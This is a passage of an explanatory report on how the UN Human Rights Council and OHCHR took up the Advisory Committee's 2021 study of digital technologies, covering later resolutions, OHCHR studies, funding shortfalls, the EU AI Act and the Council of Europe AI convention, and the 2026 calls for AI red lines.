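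The requirement for human oversight is similarly open. An official who phones the claimant and reads her file may catch a mistake, while one with 60 flags to review in a morning will probably approve most of them. An agency could claim to have a human in charge in either case, so a legislator would have to specify how much time, information and authority that person needs.

### Civil society's part in the decisions

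The strongest criticism of the February draft concerned dialogue and participation, and came from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL). ECNL counted this among its fundamental concerns in an assessment published on 15 February 2021, the opening day of the session at which the Committee discussed the draft. It also saw strengths in the draft and noted that it covered existing UN initiatives, the gaps and ways to address them.

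The Committee then had three months to revise the text. When Malhotra presented the final report, participation was still not one of the three main parts, even though the Council had asked for an "inclusive" approach as well as a holistic one. This does not prove that the Committee ignored the criticism, since Malhotra was presenting five reports in one speech and holistic governance could easily include a role for civil society. Ten non-governmental organisations spoke after him, but the Geneva Centre recorded only one comment on the digital report, from iuventum, which thought the report could have dealt more with COVID-19.

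States were more explicit in resolution 47/23, which called for the "meaningful participation" of the private sector, academia and civil society. ECNL's *UN HRC 51* (2022) welcomed similar language in later resolutions. Such language does not entitle a claimants' association to see a draft contract or demand a reply to its objections, so national law would have to provide those rights.

In the welfare example, early consultation could change the software. If it treats sudden jumps in income as a sign of fraud, claimants who work irregular shifts could tell the agency that their pay jumps every month for ordinary reasons. The agency could then have the vendor remove that signal before sending any letters. If the agency never asks them, the mistake can only be discovered through individual appeals, and some of the 490 people wrongly flagged will not know how to file one.

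## What has happened since the report?

States decided how to follow up the report before the Committee presented it to them. The Council adopted resolution 47/23 on 13 July 2021, eleven weeks before Malhotra's speech, by 44 votes to 0, with China, Eritrea and Venezuela abstaining. The Geneva Centre's *Action on Draft Resolutions* (2021) reports that China called for the vote after withdrawing three amendments. It lists the states that explained their votes but does not give the reasons for abstaining. The same three countries, along with Cameroon, abstained that day on a resolution about human rights on the Internet, so the three were probably objecting to something broader than the Committee's report.

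For the follow-up, OHCHR had to hold two expert consultations and report on technology companies and on technical standards. The UN put the cost of this work at $404,700, whereas the Committee had received no new money for its own study.

The resolution's wording shows some of the Committee's influence. Alongside a human-rights-based approach, the UN Human Rights Council stressed "a holistic understanding of technology and holistic governance and regulatory efforts", which closely matches the Committee's three-part proposal. The Council also told OHCHR to take the Committee's work into account, along with many other sources. The Council's next resolution on the subject, 53/29 of July 2023, repeated the "holistic" sentence almost unchanged but no longer mentioned the Committee or its report.

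### OHCHR's studies of companies and standards

For its 2022 study of technology companies, OHCHR collected 37 submissions and held a two-day consultation, aiming to show that the Guiding Principles work in practice for this industry. A good complaints procedure can give victims a remedy and also reveal harm that a company had missed. For example, if couriers can challenge their removal from a delivery app, their complaints may show that its fraud filter wrongly flags shared phones. Civil society groups and technology companies themselves told OHCHR that company practice still had gaps. OHCHR also wanted governments to align their rules so that companies and users would not face a patchwork of regulations.

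The Committee's report may have helped to bring about the study, but there is little sign that it shaped the contents. One footnote in the study links to an Advisory Committee document, but OHCHR said its main sources were the submissions, the consultation and its own B-Tech Project, which advises states and companies on applying the Guiding Principles to technology.

The other study, OHCHR's *Human rights and technical standard-setting processes for new and emerging digital technologies* (2023), concluded that human rights often play only a minor role when people write technical standards. These standards are agreed ways of doing something, such as loading a web page or connecting a phone to a 5G network. Companies usually follow them voluntarily, but if a company ignores them, its products may not work with anyone else's.

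For example, HTTP, the original protocol for transferring web pages, had no built-in encryption, so anyone who intercepted the traffic could read or alter it. OHCHR linked such weaknesses to the growth of mass surveillance. Most web services have since moved to HTTPS, an encrypted version, which also protects people in countries whose courts would never have ordered the change.

The people who make these choices are unrepresentative. In figures presented in 2021, Americans made up 38.9% of participants at meetings of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains the Internet's main standards. By one estimate, women made up 15% of participants there. The World Wide Web Consortium had nobody from Africa, Central America or South America in any of the bodies for which it published data. Fees, travel and years of meetings favour large companies, while a small charity may struggle to follow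 even one process.

Governments can make this problem worse by passing a general law and letting standards organisations decide what it requires in detail. OHCHR warned that these organisations, rather than public bodies, may then make critical decisions about rights. It also argued that states have a duty to make human rights due diligence mandatory for companies, a firmer position than the Committee's advice on best practices. The study covered AI only briefly, mentioning a standard for finding and removing bias in algorithms.

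### AI enters the resolutions

The 2021 resolution did not mention AI by name, but resolution 53/29, adopted eight months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, has several paragraphs on it. ChatGPT's release is a more likely reason for the change than the Committee's report.

In a resolution adopted without a vote, the UN Human Rights Council named face recognition, behavioural prediction, the scoring of individuals and realistic synthetic images as uses of AI that can seriously threaten rights without safeguards. It listed measures such as impact assessments, audits of training data for bias, human oversight and stronger enforcement by regulators. States highlighted the "need to pay particular attention" to these measures but did not promise to introduce any of them.

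The resolution also gave OHCHR the job of mapping the UN human rights bodies' existing work on digital technologies and identifying gaps. This was much closer to the systematic review the Committee had called for than the two earlier studies were. But states did not cite the Committee, so the similarity alone does not prove that they took the idea from it.

OHCHR presented its mapping report in July 2024. The Geneva Centre's *Presentation of OHCHR's Mapping Report on Human Rights* (2024) describes it as a broad overview with selected examples, and records military technology as a subject that needed more attention. The Committee had raised the same concern three years earlier. Within days, the diplomats leading informal talks on the Human Rights Council's future work put the mapping report on their agenda to discuss what the Council was already doing about AI and what more it needed to do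 (UN Human Rights Council co-facilitators, 2024).

On 7 July 2025, the Council adopted resolution 59/11 without a vote. It asked OHCHR to build on the map by explaining states' legal obligations and companies' responsibilities at every stage of a technology's life. UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council Concludes Fifty-Ninth Regular Session* (2025) reports that the resolution also requested a meeting with companies, experts and other interested groups before the sixty-fourth session. *UN Human Rights Council Adopts ROK-led Resolution* (2025), from South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that states also wanted OHCHR to bring the relevant UN human rights bodies together regularly. South Korea, which had led the drafting since 2019, presented the resolution as a way to make the various UN discussions more consistent.

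The legal study, published in June 2026, covered AI in much more detail than the earlier resolutions. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre, OHCHR argued that states' own obligations had received too little attention. OHCHR wanted due diligence to continue throughout a system's life and to include checks for harms that build up across a group, which a review of one person's case can miss.

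Many of OHCHR's recommendations concern public agencies that buy AI from private companies, according to CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*. A welfare agency that followed them would keep testing its fraud-detection software while in use, list it in a public register and let claimants have a person review the software's decisions. OHCHR also advised states not to deploy a system, or to ban a particular use, if they could not effectively reduce the risks. States had left a similar recommendation out of their own 2023 resolution.

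The UN Human Rights Council's programme (2026) lists the study in a half-hour slot on 26 June with other reports, including one on adolescent pregnancy. That left little time to discuss the duties of governments that use AI.

### Advice on request, and a shortage of money

OHCHR has also been developing a service to advise governments on digital laws and policies. The Council invited such assistance in 2021, and in 2023 it asked for more staff capacity and for technical advice that explicitly covered AI. A government drafting a law on face recognition, for instance, could ask OHCHR to check whether the police powers are too vague.

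The service works only on request, so a government that wants to keep its surveillance system secret can avoid using it. Governments that want to obey the law but lack expertise stand to gain most. The service relies on voluntary contributions. According to the United Nations' *Objective 3.2*, OHCHR planned to expand its pilot work on a narrow range of topics in 2025 and to grow further in 2026 if it could raise the money.

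In a letter of 16 June 2025, High Commissioner Volker Türk told the Council that a cash crisis across OHCHR would prevent it from doing some of the work that states had requested. The affected work included a report on digital divides, another on the cyberbullying of older people, and five regional workshops on children's safety online (OHCHR, 2025). OHCHR also said it could not report on whether anyone had followed the advice in the Committee's 2021 study of women's representation.

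The list was not final in every case, since the report on adolescent pregnancy was also on it and still reached the Council's programme in 2026. But the UN had told its departments to cut their 2026 regular budgets by 20%, and the mismatch between tasks and resources that the Committee described in 2021 had got worse.

### The Committee's later studies

In October 2022 the Council asked the Advisory Committee for two more technology studies, one on neurotechnology (devices that record or alter brain activity) and one on new technologies in the military domain. The Committee had suggested the military study in 2021, and Egypt had objected. The request for it is therefore one of the likelier direct results of the 2021 report, although its sponsors may have had their own reasons.

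Work on AI has mostly gone to OHCHR. At a 2025 session, states asked that office for the legal study of digital technologies and asked the Committee for guidelines on states' human rights duties in fighting corruption, UN Geneva reports. The guidelines are mainly about corruption, though they could affect how governments buy software, for example if a minister's relative owns the supplier.

### Binding laws in Europe

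Two European organisations wrote binding rules on AI while the UN commissioned studies. The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. In September 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, opened for signature a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

| | OHCHR's 2026 study | Council of Europe convention | EU AI Act |
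|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Nobody | States and organisations that ratify it, once it is in force | Companies and public bodies that supply or use AI in the EU |
| Private companies | Advises states to regulate them | Lets each party choose between applying the convention's duties and taking other measures | Puts duties on them directly |
| Military AI | Covered | Leaves out national defence | Leaves out systems used only for military purposes |
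| Enforcement | None | National remedies, and reports to the other parties | National regulators and, for banned practices, fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover |

The convention needs five ratifications, including three by Council of Europe members, before it takes effect. Even then, people's protection will depend on what each country does domestically. The United Kingdom signed on the day the convention opened for signature. Two years later, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, still listed poor transparency, the lack of an effective remedy and the limits of human oversight among the problems with existing protections.

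The AI Act has more force, though part of it does not apply yet. Its bans took effect in February 2025. Legislators also added a right to complain to a regulator, which was not in the Commission's 2021 proposal. But in July 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. A public agency that uses AI to decide who gets benefits therefore does not have to assess the effects on fundamental rights under the Act until December 2027.

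The delay happened partly because European standards organisations had not finished the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow. This is a practical drawback of leaving the standards to these organisations, an approach OHCHR questioned in 2023.

There is no good evidence that the Committee's report influenced either law, and work on both began before the report was issued. A Council of Europe committee had completed a feasibility study for a convention by December 2020, and the European Commission published its proposal a month before the date of the Committee's report. The European Union also sent evidence to the Committee and spoke about the draft report, so any influence was probably European influence on the report.

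### Testing Yilma's criticism

In 2023, Kinfe Yilma criticised the UN's work on emerging technologies for being fragmented, repeating European standards and lacking depth. The work has since continued, so later events are a fair test of all three criticisms.

He was largely right about fragmentation. The activities that OHCHR could not afford in 2025 came from separate resolutions on the Internet, children's safety and cyberbullying, each with its own report or meetings. Türk urged the Council to reduce duplication when it created new tasks. The 2024 map and the regular meetings requested in 2025 are sensible responses, but neither stops a group of states from proposing another resolution on its preferred subject. UN officials can discover at a meeting that two offices are writing nearly the same report, but only the Council can cancel one of them.

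The charge of repeating European standards is harder to judge. OHCHR's recommendations on impact assessments and public registers resemble parts of the AI Act, which requires both for some high-risk systems. This resemblance is not necessarily a fault, because a country without an AI law may want a tested idea. But the EU's own delays show that these rules are difficult to apply even with well-funded regulators. OHCHR also went beyond the European laws by including military uses, which matter more than public registers to people living near a battlefield.

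Yilma's complaint about a lack of depth applies more to the resolutions than to the studies behind them. In the resolutions, states have mostly listed risks and safeguards without explaining how a regulator should weigh them. OHCHR's report on standards examined individual protocols and who attends the meetings, and its 2026 study examined procurement contracts and trade secrets in detail. Neither provides the model law Yilma had hoped for, and the Council did not ask for one in 2021, 2023 or 2025. A small country that wants to regulate AI now has better explanations of its obligations, but it still has to write the legislation itself.

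### The debate in 2026

By 2026, debate at the Council had turned to the power of AI companies and the governments that support them. Irene Khan, the special rapporteur on freedom of expression, devoted her last report, dated 11 June, to this subject. According to CADE's *UN Special Rapporteur addresses state and corporate power*, she was concerned that a few platforms and AI companies control much of the information people see, while states use security laws, surveillance and digital identity systems to restrict lawful speech. She called for independent regulators, stronger data protection and more openness from companies.

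Khan also criticised the United States for using tariffs and sanctions to discourage other countries from regulating its platforms and AI companies, as Dawn's *Freedom of expression 'shrinking dangerously'* (2026) reports. The United States had co-sponsored the 2021 resolution on digital technologies. Her criticism complicates the Committee's point about economic interests, since a small country that wants human rights rules for technology may now hesitate to adopt them because a trading partner could punish its exporters.

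Dolgoff's *Freedom of Expression in the Digital Sphere* (2026) describes the debate on 17 June, in which states and civil society groups discussed how to protect expression without blocking innovation. The Council later asked OHCHR for another study, on cross-border threats to free expression, including the misuse of AI. The study is due at the sixty-seventh session, according to Media Rights Agenda's *Landmark UN Human Rights Council Resolution*.

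On 7 September, Türk went further and called on governments to agree on "red lines" for AI and set up independent checks of its safety, as Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'* (2026) reports. He also planned to write to AI companies to urge them to reduce the risks they could already control. He warned of a possible "existential risk to humanity", according to Euronews' *UN rights chief warns AI could pose 'existential risk to humanity'* (2026); the Committee's seven kinds of harm in 2021 included nothing comparable. In the same speech, he said that a handful of men held almost unlimited power over AI, according to Stanciuc's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026).

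Red lines would need a way to find out whether a company or government has crossed one, which the Council's resolutions have lacked. An inspector would need access to systems that companies treat as trade secrets and armies treat as classified. The Council cannot order that access, so the governments of the countries where AI companies are based would have to grant it.

Countries brought competing proposals on AI to the session Türk opened. When the session ended a month later, a statement from Bern described AI as its focus. According to the statement, reposted in *The impact of AI on human rights* (Ziegler, 2026), a Swiss-led coalition also secured two resolutions on transitional justice (the work of dealing with past atrocities), where AI could make a major difference. For example, investigators might use it to search millions of pages of police archives for the names of missing people.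 The broader meeting on digital technologies that states requested in 2025 is due before the Council's sixty-fourth session, in early 2027.
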